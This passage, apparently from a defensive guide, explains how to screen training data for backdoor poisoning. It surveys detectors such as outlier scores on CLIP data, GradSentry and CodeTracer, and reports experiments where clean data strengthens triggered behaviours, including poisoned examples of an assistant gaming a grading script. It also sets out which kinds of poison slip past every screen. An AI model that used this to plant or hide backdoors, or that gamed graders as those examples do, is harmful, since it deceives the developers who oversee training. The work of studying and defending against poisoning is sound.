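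A defender also can't calculate either number for real data, because both require knowing which examples are poisoned. Both numbers are useful in experiments with planted poison, where researchers can use purity to compare many settings before retraining models for a few of them.

### A newer code model

Le and colleagues also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent language model for code, but only at a 1% poison share. They again used knowledge of the attack to choose the optimised settings, which included k = 50.

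| Trigger | Attack success, k = 10 | Attack success, k = 50 | Purity, k = 10 | Purity, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 25% | 12.5% | 99.9555% | 99.9557% |
| Grammatical | 100% | 50% | 99.9568% | 99.9568% |
| Fixed | 100% | 100% | 99.9076% | 99.9176% |

For the grammatical trigger, attack success halved while purity stayed the same to four decimal places. The drop may be due to chance, since a test with eight or fewer triggered functions would produce rates like 12.5%, 25% and 50%. In both runs with this trigger, fewer than one in 2,000 remaining examples was poisoned, but the backdoor still worked at least half the time.

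### Local outlier scores for images with captions

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, tested a different approach on data for CLIP. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that an image and its caption get similar vectors and mismatched pairs get different ones. The data has no classes, and a tiny amount of poison can be enough for an attack. Poisoning 0.01% of the data with a small black-and-white patch gave a 100% attack success rate. That is about 230 of the 2.3 million image-caption pairs the team was able to download from CC3M, a public collection.

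Instead of looking for one direction along which the whole dataset varies, the defender can check whether an image is isolated from its neighbours. The procedure starts, like the spectral test, with a model trained on the suspect data:

1. Take a random batch of 2,048 pairs and compute the vectors of the images and captions.
2. For each image, measure the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the batch, with k = 16.
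3. Repeat until every image in the dataset has a score, and remove or review those with the highest.

The random batch is essential because poisoned images tend to lie close together and far from clean ones. In the full dataset, a poisoned image would have other poisoned images for neighbours. If 0.01% of images are poisoned, a batch that contains one poisoned image contains only 0.2 others on average, so that image's neighbours are nearly all clean and far away.

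Distance alone can also flag clean images in a sparse region, such as photographs of a rare subject. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) corrects for this by dividing an image's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour by the same distance for each of its k neighbours, then averaging the ratios. An image whose k-th neighbour is 0.9 away scores 3 if that distance is 0.3 for each of its neighbours, and 1 if it is 0.9 for them too.

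Another version, called dimensionality-aware outlier detection, raises each ratio to the power of the data's estimated local dimension. In two dimensions, the ratio of 3 becomes 9, because a circle with three times the radius has nine times the area.

With a ResNet-50 image encoder, SLOF had an AUROC between 0.971 and nearly 1 on each of the ten attacks that Huang and colleagues tried. The lowest score was for clean-label poison, where the patch appears only on images whose captions already mention the attacker's target. With ViT-B/16, another common image encoder, the AUROC was only 0.715 for that attack and below 0.9 for two others. A defender can screen the data with ResNet-50 and then train any other encoder on what remains.

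Anti-Backdoor Learning, which flags examples with unusually low loss early in training, did poorly, with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.64 for ResNet-50. In CLIP training, an example's loss also depends on the other pairs in its batch, which makes it a noisy signal. Huang and colleagues left out the spectral test and SPECTRE because both rely on class labels, so the results don't show how well a pooled version of either would have worked.

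Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.999 raises many false alarms when poison is this rare. To catch 95% of the patch attack's 230 images, SLOF had to flag 0.25% of the clean ones, roughly 5,750, so fewer than 4% of the flagged images would be poisoned. For clean-label poison, it had to flag 11% of the clean images, over 250,000.

### Neighbourhood size and poison share

The test assumes that a poisoned image's k-th neighbour is clean. If a batch contains more than k other poisoned images, they could take up all the nearest places. These are the results for the patch attack with different amounts of poison:

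| Poison share of the whole dataset | Other poisoned images in a batch, on average | k | AUROC, distance only | AUROC, SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 16 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1% | 20 | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 102 | 16 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| 10% | 205 | 16 | 0.954 | 0.630 |
| 10% | 205 | 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At 10%, SLOF did little better than guessing until k was larger than the number of poisoned images in the batch. When a poisoned image's neighbours are also poisoned, they are just as isolated as it is, so the ratio falls towards 1. The results at 1% and 5% are better than this explanation predicts, since those batches already held enough poisoned images to make up all 16 neighbours. The poisoned images may have been less tightly packed than the explanation assumes.

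Huang and colleagues consider 16 a sensible default because poisoning even 5% of a web-scale dataset would be very expensive. They say 256 would also work, because detection hardly changed between the two values in their other tests. The larger value seems safer for a defender who doesn't know the poison share.

### Cost and retraining

Scoring the whole dataset took about 15 minutes on four A100 processors, or one processor-hour. Training the CLIP model that supplies the vectors took about another 100 processor-hours. The claim that the method cleans a dataset in 15 minutes is therefore true only for someone who already has a model trained on that dataset.

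Huang and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring 10% of the data and retrained. Attack success fell below 1% for seven of nine attacks. It was still 9.6% for an attack that used a photo filter as its trigger, and 15% for one with several triggers and several targets. The model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures changed by at most one percentage point.

Removing between 230 and 2,300 poisoned pairs meant discarding 230,000 pairs in total, but many of the others were not worth keeping. The high-scoring pairs included placeholder images with a notice that the original was no longer available, still paired with the original captions.

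### The birthday cake in CC3M

Huang and colleagues also scored the original, unpoisoned CC3M. The highest-scoring images included an odd set of similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. There were 798 of these pictures, about 0.03% of the dataset.

They suspected that the cake worked as a backdoor that nobody had planted. To test this, they used an optimiser to adjust one of the cake pictures until adding it to other images made the model match them with the cake caption. The adjusted picture worked on 92% of ImageNet test images with their own CLIP model, and on 99% with a public OpenCLIP model trained on a larger collection called CC12M.

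An optimiser can often find a pattern that fools a model that has no backdoor, so as a control they ran the same procedure with a caption about great white sharks. The two resulting patterns worked on 45% and 13% of images. This supports their conclusion, but the comparison isn't fair because the shark patterns started from random noise and the cake pattern from a real cake.

This could be called a backdoor or a strongly learned feature, the same ambiguity that Khaddaj and colleagues raised with their tennis ball example. Either way, the defender would want to know about it. Counting repeated captions would have found these pictures without training a model.

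### GradSentry

The methods above first train a model on the suspect data. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to screen fine-tuning data before a language model trains on it. The screen uses gradients instead of representations. An example's gradient is the set of changes to the model's weights that would most quickly reduce its loss on that example.

GradSentry looks only at the gradient for the output layer, which turns the model's internal vector into a score for every possible next token. This gradient is a large matrix, and the method asks how evenly it is spread over different directions:

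1. Compute the gradient matrix for one example and keep the first eighth of its rows and columns.
2. Find its 16 largest singular values, which measure how strong the matrix is in each of its main directions.
3. Divide each by their sum, so that the resulting shares p add up to 1.
4. Calculate the normalised entropy, −Σ p log p / log 16.
5. Flag the example if the result is above a threshold.

The entropy is 0 if one direction has all the strength and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. With only four singular values and a divisor of log 4, the values 97, 1, 1 and 1 give an entropy of 0.12, while 40, 30, 20 and 10 give 0.92.

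The method sets the threshold from a smoothed histogram of all the scores, so the defender doesn't have to guess what share of the data is poisoned. If the histogram has two clear peaks, one for clean examples and one for poison, the threshold is the lowest point between them. Otherwise, it is 0.7.

Zhao and colleagues reason that a clean example mostly strengthens what the model already does, so its gradient has a few dominant directions. With a poisoned example, the model has to learn both the normal task and the link between trigger and output, which spreads the gradient over more directions. The method therefore relies on the assumptions that poison changes the answer noticeably and that clean answers are already likely under the base model.

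### GradSentry's results

The GradSentry experiments used Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model, and four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 training examples each. In each experiment, 10% of the dataset was poisoned with one of four triggers: rare tokens, a fixed sentence, words in two separate places, or a biblical writing style.

GradSentry found all the poison in all 16 combinations, and attack success after fine-tuning was 0%, compared with between 50% and 99.5% without a defence. On three of the datasets, at least about 95% of the flagged examples were poisoned. On the fourth, WebQA, the scores of clean and poisoned examples overlapped more, and between 42% and 46% of the flagged examples were clean.

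Two rival filters, CUBE and GraCeFul, protected the model about as well, holding attack success to at most 0.3%. CUBE clusters examples by their representations and GraCeFul by their gradients. GraCeFul missed about a tenth of the poison in WebQA, roughly 35 to 39 examples, but the attack never succeeded, so perfect recall made no measurable difference here. ONION, which deletes words that look out of place, often left attack success above 90%. CleanGen, which checks the model's output during generation, stopped nearly all the attacks but made the answers much less accurate.

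GradSentry's advantages are clearer in unusual conditions. It found all the poison even when poison made up as little as 1% or as much as 90% of the data, whereas the clustering methods did much worse once poison was the majority. When there was no poison, it kept 97% of the data on average, compared with 79% for GraCeFul and 73% for CUBE. It was also faster, at 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, though a million examples would still take about 6 to 14 hours.

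The choice of layer mattered as much as it did for code. Some gradients from the last block worked almost as well as those from the output layer. With gradients from several of the middle layers, the automatic threshold flagged nearly every example, clean or poisoned.

### What the entropy score may be measuring

A simpler explanation for these results may be that the poisoned answers were short. Every attack added the same phrase, an invitation to click on a malicious link, to the end of a short answer. The gradient of the output layer is a sum with one term for each token the model learns to produce, and each term adds at most one new direction. The gradient for an answer of T tokens therefore has at most T nonzero singular values, and its normalised entropy is at most log T / log 16.

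The limit is 0.25 for a two-token answer and 0.65 for a six-token answer. If the loss covers only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, no answer of six tokens or fewer can pass the fallback threshold of 0.7, regardless of its content. The poisoned answers were longer than the clean ones because of the added phrase, so the score could partly reflect length.

Comparing poisoned answers with clean answers of the same length would settle this. Until someone publishes that comparison, a defender whose data includes long answers, such as explanations or code, should expect more false alarms than these experiments produced. A short poisoned answer, such as a single wrong word, might go unflagged.

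The shared phrase also makes this an easy case for other screens. A search for repeated passages would have returned between 340 and 500 answers containing the same link. Zhao and colleagues did not test attacks whose output varied between examples, and they leave pretraining data for future work.

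## What can pass every screen

Running several screens helps most when they miss different examples. Suppose two screens each catch 90% of 250 poisoned documents. If their misses are unrelated, two or three documents get past both. If they miss the same documents, 25 get through and the second screen has added nothing. Screens that share an assumption tend to miss the same poison:

| Assumption | Screens that rely on it |
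|---|---|
| Poison is a minority of the examples under comparison | Confident learning, nearest-neighbour votes, spectral test, SPECTRE, activation clustering, local outlier scores |
| Poisoned and clean examples have different average representations | Spectral test, SPECTRE, activation clustering |
| Poisoned examples look unusual one at a time | Schema checks, label checks, loss filters, GradSentry, human review |
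| Poison has the same effect whatever else is in the training data | Any test that trains a model on one delivery alone |

### When poison is not the minority

An outlier test defines normal by the majority of the data. In Tamang's experiments, when poison made up half of a class, the spectral score did little better than guessing and activation clustering flagged nothing. A poisoned majority also distorts the covariance estimate in SPECTRE, the votes in nearest-neighbour methods and the thresholds in confident learning.

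Poison can pass a screen that compares examples within a group if it makes up most of that group, even when it is a small share of the whole dataset. A small class, a rare language or one vendor's delivery may be mostly poison in an otherwise clean dataset. If every example in a delivery is poisoned, none of them stands out, and a rule that removes the 15% with the highest outlier scores removes an arbitrary 15% of them.

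GradSentry is a partial exception because it scores each example separately, so it can still work when most of the data is poison.

### When the averages are close together

The variance that poison adds is proportional to the square of the gap between the poisoned and clean averages. In the earlier example, with a poison share of 5%, halving the gap from 6 to 3 would cut the added variance to 0.43, and a gap of 1 would add only 0.05.

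SPECTRE's whitening helps when the gap between clean and poisoned images lies in a direction of low variance, but the gap must already exist. Activation clustering needs a gap too, since k-means separates groups by their averages. If the network has already merged the clean and poisoned images by the layer being examined, as Hayase and colleagues suspected for dogs labelled as cats, all three tests will probably miss the same images. Trying another layer or network is then more useful than running a third test on the same vectors.

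An attacker may also design poison to evade such tests. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang showing that poison can get past data-cleaning defences on simple classification tasks.

### When no single example is suspicious

If poison shifted a score by a tenth of a standard deviation, a randomly chosen poisoned example would outrank a randomly chosen clean one 53% of the time, so no threshold on that score would separate the two well. A human reviewer would do no better if the poisoned examples looked normal.

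Text with no visible connection to the behaviour it teaches can pass every screen. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model learned to prefer owls from number sequences that an owl-preferring model had written. Someone checking those sequences would see only numbers. Near-duplicate search doesn't help when the examples have little text in common, such as documents that share only a trigger.

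In Draganov and colleagues' tests, representation-based screens left the planted behaviour largely in place. However, the tests were harder than those the screens were designed for, because the screens used general-purpose sentence embeddings and all of the data was poisoned.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack needed about 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text surrounded them. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data made the poison much more effective.

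The clearest experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model with about 8 billion parameters. The poison was 5,000 lists of numbers, written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. Every request for a list mentioned a user called Michael, and none of the lists contained a German word. After fine-tuning on these lists alone, the model never answered in German.

Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. The model now answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for the other names.

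Longer training doesn't explain this, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Even twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German at most 4% of the time. With the training set size fixed at 30,000, the rate was 0% when all the lists were clean, 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and 0% when all were poisoned.

The same pattern appeared in three quite different experiments. All of these rates are for inputs that contain the trigger:

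| Behaviour | Poison without contrasting clean data | Poison with contrasting clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading a marked digit as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the second experiment, the poison was outdated bird names and the clean data was current ones. Another language model graded the answers, and Clarke and colleagues found it lenient, so the 71.9% figure may be too high.

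The third experiment is the most relevant to safety. Its poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the grading criterion of a small task. They included a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, that made passing the grading script the only goal. Developers use such "inoculation prompts" hoping that the model will link the bad behaviour to the request and behave normally without it.

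Every training set in this experiment had 970 examples. When all of them were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When 80% of the examples were replaced with clean ones, leaving about 194 poisoned, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary assistant prompt the rate was only 4.5%, so a test without the inoculation prompt would have missed this increase.

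Those figures are averages over three runs, each measured at the point in training where the rate was highest. They show a real increase, but the finished model still gave an acceptable answer about five times out of six.

In the digit experiment, the poison was pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and the label 7, but the 60.5% is for patched pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Even without the extra clean data, the classifier nearly always classified patched pictures of 0 to 4 as 7. The poison was therefore harmful by itself, and anyone who tested it on those digits would have noticed. The clean data made the patch also work as a trigger on digits that had never carried it in training.

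When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the German experiment, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried. The clean data also had to resemble the poison. In the misalignment experiment, the rate was 6.0% with school mathematics problems as the clean data, no higher than with poison alone, and 9.7% with general instructions. The effect also required at least about 500 poison examples for Qwen3-8B with 100,000 clean lists, so a screen that removes most of the poison can still prevent the backdoor.

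*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) states at the start of its summary that the models were small and the datasets purpose-built. Apart from the digit classifier, the experiments used two language models of about 4 and 8 billion parameters. Nearly all the experiments trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and none involved pretraining. With a different dataset, of risky financial advice, the poison worked well without any clean data, and adding clean data did not strengthen it. We don't yet know how often the effect would occur in data that an organisation buys.

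### The regression explanation

Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a regression that has two features, the task (such as continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (such as the name Michael). The regression has to work out which of them predicts the trait, meaning the planted behaviour:

| Example | Task present? | Trigger present? | Trait present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
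| Clean, same task | Yes | No | No |
| Later chat prompt with the trigger | No | Yes | To be predicted |

From the first row alone, we can't tell whether the trait depends on the task, the trigger or a mixture of the two. They use ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and so favours smaller ones when several explanations fit equally well. The task affects the whole request and answer while the trigger is a single name, so a smaller coefficient on the task is enough to fit the data. The regression therefore links the trait to the task. A later chat prompt contains the trigger but not the task, so the trait doesn't appear.

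The second row rules out that explanation, because the task is present and the trait is not. Only the trigger is left.

The share of the trait that appears on chat prompts with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express the penalties on the task and the trigger as numbers of examples. Clarke and colleagues choose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and q = 1, the regression gives:

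| Clean examples | Share linked to the task | Share linked to the trigger (L) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 76% |

The two shares don't add up to 100% because the penalty shrinks both.

If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3% no matter how much clean data there is. The amount of poison also limits L to at most 1/(1 + c/nₚ), which is 77% for 5,000 poisoned examples, 25% for 500 and 6% for 100.

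Measurements inside two of the models trained on number lists support the explanation. Clarke and colleagues first measured how an instruction to answer in German moves the original model's activations, and found a shift of length 736. They then measured how far training had moved the activations in the same direction. In a model trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists, the movement was 100 for prompts with the name Michael and 51 for other prompts. So the poison had shifted the activations slightly on both kinds of prompt, but too little to affect the answers. In a model trained on the mixture, the movement was 600 with the name and very small without it.

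Clarke and colleagues call the regression a simplified hypothesis, and it doesn't explain every result. It predicts that poison alone will have almost no effect in any quantity, but 50,000 poisoned lists were enough for the smaller language model to learn the backdoor without clean data. For closely matching clean data, it predicts the strongest effect when half the dataset is poisoned. The measured peak was at 30%, though its position varied between experiments.

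### Approving batches separately

An organisation that receives data in batches may test each one by fine-tuning a small trial model on it, and approve the batch if the model behaves normally. The 5,000 German-instructed lists would pass, even if the tester used the name Michael, and so would the 100,000 clean lists. The backdoor would first appear in the final model, after the organisation had approved all its training data.

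Spectral tests on the separate batches would probably fail too, because a network trained on the poisoned batch alone has barely learned the trigger. In this example the whole batch is poisoned, which also violates the tests' assumption that poisoned examples are a minority.

The defender can still check checksums, file formats and permitted fields batch by batch, because those results don't depend on the other data. Tests that use a trained model should run on the full mixture, in the proportions planned for the final run, and again whenever a source joins or the proportions change. The defender might save compute by instead mixing each new batch with trusted examples of the same task before the trial run, which would supply the contrast the batch lacks on its own, but nobody appears to have tested this as a screen.

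Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as a template or a tag naming the model that wrote the answers, before mixing data from different sources. Their regression implies that the trait would then have no trigger to attach to. They haven't tested the idea, and it wouldn't remove a trigger that is part of the content.

The same thing could happen without an attacker. Developers sometimes train one model on the answers of several specialised models. If one of those models has an unwanted trait, its subject area could act as the trigger and the other models' answers as the clean contrast. The new model might then show the trait only when answering questions on that subject.

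### Comparing with a clean reference dataset

A clean reference dataset gives the defender an outside standard of normal, so it can expose a delivery that is mostly or entirely poisoned. Comparing averages against it can also reveal a shift too small to see in one example. In the earlier case, poison shifted a score by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the defender compares the average scores of 4,000 suspect examples and 4,000 clean ones, the standard error of the difference is √(2/4,000), or 0.022 standard deviations. The shift is then 4.5 standard errors, which would be very unlikely by chance. The comparison shows that something is wrong with the delivery, but not which examples to remove.

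Comparing a dataset with a clean version exposes poison only if the comparison uses the right feature. Draganov and colleagues compared word frequencies in their poisoned datasets with those in clean versions of the same datasets, a better reference than a real defender is likely to have. The check flagged 4.3% to 5.4% of the poisoned examples, and a similar check flagged 3.6% of clean ones, so it barely detected the poison. It did catch every poisoned example in an older attack that used a conspicuous made-up word.

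Gradients may contain information that word counts miss. *GhostBusters*, a November 2026 post by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, tests a method called GradDiff on the poisoned and clean datasets from the Phantom Transfer work. The post reports that GradDiff identified the planted trait without supervision, so the defender doesn't have to specify what to look for. Two answers with nearly the same words can have slightly different gradients, and if the difference has the same direction in thousands of examples, averaging will make it visible.

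These datasets are a favourable test because the clean one closely matches the poisoned one. If a defender's reference dataset came from another vendor, the gradients would also reflect differences in style, topic and answer length, and the planted trait could be a minor part of the total difference.

### Auditing the trained model

An auditor can also train the model and then test its behaviour. Draganov and colleagues asked their models direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and used another language model to judge whether something seemed wrong. The judge flagged 100% of the evaluations when the planted preference was always active, compared with 30% for an unpoisoned model. The difference is useful, but an auditor who rejected models after a single flagged evaluation would reject a clean model 30% of the time.

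Direct questions were much less effective when the preference needed a trigger. Petri, an automated framework in which one language model interrogates another and a third judges the conversation, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones, whether or not the preference needed a trigger.

The auditor's main problem is finding the trigger, and the training data can provide candidates. In the inoculation-prompt experiment, a prompt that only resembled the real one raised the rate of misaligned answers to 9.5%, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model. An auditor could therefore build test prompts from the system prompts, names and templates in the dataset, including those that occur in only one source. Testing 1,000 of these with 50 questions each would produce 50,000 answers, too many for a person to read but feasible for an automated judge.

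*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, from the research organisation Forethought, recommends that AI companies test a trained model's behaviour, examine its internals, and keep a tamper-proof record of all training data. Such a record makes it harder to slip in unscreened data. It doesn't reveal whether a properly recorded delivery was poisoned before it arrived, but it preserves the evidence for a later investigation.

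### Tracing a bad output back to its data

If a deployed model does something harmful, the defender has a new clue, because the output shows what the attacker wanted. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* describes CodeTracer, a July 2026 system from researchers at the University of Louisville and the University of North Texas. It starts with one harmful code suggestion and the prompt that produced it, then searches the fine-tuning data in three stages:

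1. A language model summarises what makes the suggested code unsafe, leaving out surface details such as variable names.
2. A code encoder searches the training files for similar logic and keeps the 500 closest matches.
3. A language model compares each of the 500 with the summary and decides whether it contains the same unsafe pattern.

In a test of CodeTracer, researchers hid a small number of poisoned examples among more than a million Python files from GitHub. CodeTracer missed fewer than 3% of them, and removing the files it identified brought the attack success rate close to zero. Each investigation took about 47 seconds and cost about 33 cents. The miss rate stayed at a few percent when attackers padded the poisoned code or added comments meant to mislead the language model.

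The three unsafe patterns in the test also occur in ordinary code, which makes false alarms hard to judge. One of them is turning off certificate checks in web requests, which programmers sometimes do for convenience. Help Net Security points out that a low false-positive rate means little unless the clean test files include such code. If 2,000 harmless files in a company's own data turned off certificate checks, they could take up most of the 500 places in the second stage and push poisoned files off the list.

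CodeTracer also searches for training examples that resemble the bad output, so it would have no way to trace a German answer back to a list of numbers. Influence functions may work better there, because they estimate how much a model's output would change if one training example had less weight, regardless of what the example looks like. Li (2025), in *Detecting Instruction Fine-tuning Attack on Language Models with Influence Function*, applies them to poisoned fine-tuning data and notes that the computation they require has traditionally limited their use on large models.

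Even an accurate influence estimate could mislead the defender when clean data strengthens the poison. In the regression example with 5,000 poisoned and 1,000 clean lists, removing one clean list would weaken the backdoor about 23 times as much as removing one poisoned list. The highest-ranked examples would therefore be clean. Deleting them would leave all the poison in the dataset, and the backdoor would return as soon as the organisation added more clean data of the same kind.

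## Setting thresholds and testing the whole screen

A defender who runs several screens should decide beforehand what to do with the results. Otherwise, whoever finds 10,000 flagged records the day before a training run will probably delete all of them or ignore them. The defender has four options:

- **Accept** the record, which sends it to the next screen.
- **Quarantine** it, which keeps it out of training but in storage.
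- **Review** it, which means that a person reads it together with related records.
- **Reject the source**, which drops everything that came from it, including records that no screen flagged.

### One procedure

| Step | What the defender runs | What to do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checksums and provenance | Download the file again; reject the source if nobody can explain a second mismatch |
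| 2 | Schema, hidden-character and frequency checks | Quarantine the faulty records; review the source if most of them came from it |
| 3 | Near-duplicate search and cluster report | Quarantine and review the whole cluster |
| 4 | Label checks with a trained model | Review the records, starting with any group that has the same wrong label |
| 5 | Outlier tests on representations or gradients | Review the flagged records as a group, next to a random sample of the rest |
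| 6 | Steps 2 to 5 again on the merged dataset | Return to the sources of the flagged records |

Records that pass all six steps go into training.

The first three steps mostly need only the data, while the fourth and fifth need a model and sometimes an extra training run. Rejecting a bad source early avoids that work. It also keeps the source's records out of the training data for the checking models, which might otherwise learn the trigger and miss the poison.

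The cluster report has to come before deletion because the surplus copies are the evidence. It's safest if each screen only flags records and never deletes them. Steps 4 and 5 can then run on one copy from each cluster, so that 240 copies of one text don't become one another's nearest neighbours.

The merged dataset needs its own test for three reasons. A marked image may come from one vendor and its original from another, and only a search across both vendors' data will find the pair. Ten sources with 25 poisoned documents each may all look normal, but together they supply 250. And Clarke and colleagues found that clean data from one source can strengthen poison from another.

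Later updates to the training data need the same checks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) describes real poisoning attacks on Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from new data after their release.

### The arithmetic of rare poison

Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 records, 250 of them poisoned, and a screen has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Then:

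- poison flagged = 0.90 × 250 = 225
- clean records flagged = 0.01 × 999,750 ≈ 9,998
- precision = 225 / (225 + 9,998) ≈ 2.2%
- poison left = 250 − 225 = 25

About 44 of every 45 flagged records are clean, even though the screen flags only 1% of clean records. For half of the flagged records to be poison at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.02%.

Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but also the recall. The next table assumes that clean and poisoned records both have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, far enough apart to give 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate:

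| False-positive rate | Recall | Clean records flagged | Precision | Poison left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 99,975 | 0.25% | 2 or 3 |
| 1% | 90% | 9,998 | 2.2% | 25 |
| 0.1% | 70% | 1,000 | 15% | 76 |
| 0.01% | 46% | 100 | 53% | 136 |

The best row depends on how much poison the model can tolerate and how many records people can read. Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack failed with 100 documents, so the third row might be good enough against that attack. But the code-model backdoor that AISLE cites needed only about 20 poisoned samples, and only the first row leaves fewer than that.

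In practice, the defender doesn't know the distribution of the poison's scores, but they can run the screen on a trusted batch and choose the threshold that flags as many clean records as the reviewers can handle. They can then estimate recall at that threshold with planted examples, described below. The defender should fix the threshold before looking at the results for the new data, because they may be tempted to raise it if the list of flagged records is long.

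### Adding a second screen

Suppose the defender adds a second screen with the same recall and false-positive rate. As in the previous section's example, that leaves two or three poisoned records if the errors are unrelated and 25 if they are identical. The choice between flagging a record when either screen objects and flagging it only when both do also matters:

| Rule | Poison left | Clean records flagged | Precision |
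|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 25 | 9,998 | 2.2% |
| Either screen objects, unrelated errors | 2 or 3 | 19,895 | 1.2% |
| Both screens object, unrelated errors | 47 or 48 | 100 | 67% |
| Either rule, identical errors | 25 | 9,998 | 2.2% |

Multiplying miss rates assumes that screens fail independently, so the estimate becomes implausibly low as the defender adds more screens. If five screens with 90% recall each were applied to 250 poisoned documents, multiplying would predict that 0.0025 documents remain on average. But if all five relied on the same false assumption and missed the same documents, 25 would remain.

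NIST cites work by Severi and colleagues, who found both the spectral test and activation clustering ineffective against clean-label backdoor poison in training data for malware classifiers. A defender who multiplied the two tests' miss rates from image experiments would have badly underestimated the chance of poison passing both.

The useful measure of a second screen is its recall on the poisoned records that the first screen missed. If the first screen misses 25 of 250 poisoned records and the second catches 5 of those 25, the second screen's recall on them is 20%, whatever its recall on all 250. Measuring this requires a test with known poison.

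### Removing flagged records or reviewing them

Deleting all 10,223 flagged records takes no staff time but removes 1% of the clean data. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take about 85 hours, or two weeks of one person's work.

A screen that removes 1% of clean records on average can remove a much larger share of rare data. Suppose 1,000 of the records are in an uncommon dialect and an outlier test flags 300 of them. Those 300 are only 3% of the clean records flagged, but deleting them would remove 30% of the model's examples of that dialect.

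Review also lets some poison back into the dataset, because reviewers restore examples they don't recognise as poisoned. If they recognise 80% of the 225 poisoned examples that were flagged, they restore the other 45, and 70 remain in the dataset instead of 25. The professional annotators in Zeng and colleagues' study missed over 86% of clean-label poison. At that rate, reviewers would restore more than 190 of the 225, leaving more than 215 poisoned examples in the dataset.

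Reviewing a random sample of the flagged records is a sensible compromise. A sample of 300 takes two and a half hours to read and would include six or seven poisoned records on average, with about a 0.1% chance of including none. A random 300 from the whole dataset would have only a 7% chance of including any. The sample can reveal an attack that people can recognise, and the defender can then decide what to do with the rest of the flagged records.

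Sorting the flagged records by source may show where the poison came from. Suppose all 250 poisoned records came from one vendor who supplied 5,000. The screen flags about 273 of that vendor's records, or 5.5%, compared with 1% everywhere else. Rejecting all the vendor's records removes all the poison, including the 25 records that the screen missed. It also discards 4,750 clean records, less than half as many as deleting every flagged record would. This doesn't work if the attacker spread the poison over hundreds of sources.

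### Testing the screen with planted examples

To measure recall, the defender needs poison whose location they know. They can plant harmless marked examples in a copy of the dataset, for instance with a made-up word as the mark and a fixed sentence about the weather as the planted answer. The test has six steps:

1. Copy the dataset to an isolated environment, and store the list of planted records where the people running the screens can't see it.
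2. Plant one type of example at a time, in several quantities, such as 25, 100, 250 and 1,000.
3. Run every screen in the usual order with the usual thresholds, and record which screens flagged each planted example.
4. Train a model on what remains, and measure how often the mark produces the planted answer.
5. Repeat with different marks and random seeds.
6. Delete the copy and its models, and search the real dataset for the marks to confirm that none got in.

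Each type should test a different assumption:

| Planted type | Screen that should catch it |
|---|---|
| Documents from one template | Near-duplicate search |
| Marked copies of existing records, with the label changed | Cluster report and label checks |
| Unrelated documents that share only the mark | Phrase counts and outlier tests |
| Marked records with correct labels | Outlier tests |
| Marked records that make up most of one small source | Comparison with a clean reference |

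The VirusTotal case is a reason to include altered copies when testing the screen, because, according to NIST, the attackers submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family.

Step 4 needs three comparison models. A model trained on the planted data without screening shows whether the backdoor works. If it doesn't, a low attack success rate after screening isn't evidence that the screen worked. A model trained on screened data with no planted examples shows how much the screen reduces accuracy. A third model, trained after removing as many records at random as the screen removed, shows how much of the improvement comes from having less data.

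Measuring recall alone would take much less compute, but Le and colleagues found with code models that recall is a poor proxy for protection. If training the full model takes too much compute, the defender can train a smaller one, though the larger model might learn a backdoor from fewer examples.

Small tests leave a screen's recall uncertain. If a screen catches all 25 planted examples, its true recall could still be as low as 89%, at 95% confidence. If it catches 100 out of 100, the lower bound is 97%. These figures hold only if the examples are independent, but a screen often catches or misses every example with the same mark, so testing ten different marks is more informative than planting ten times as many examples with one mark.

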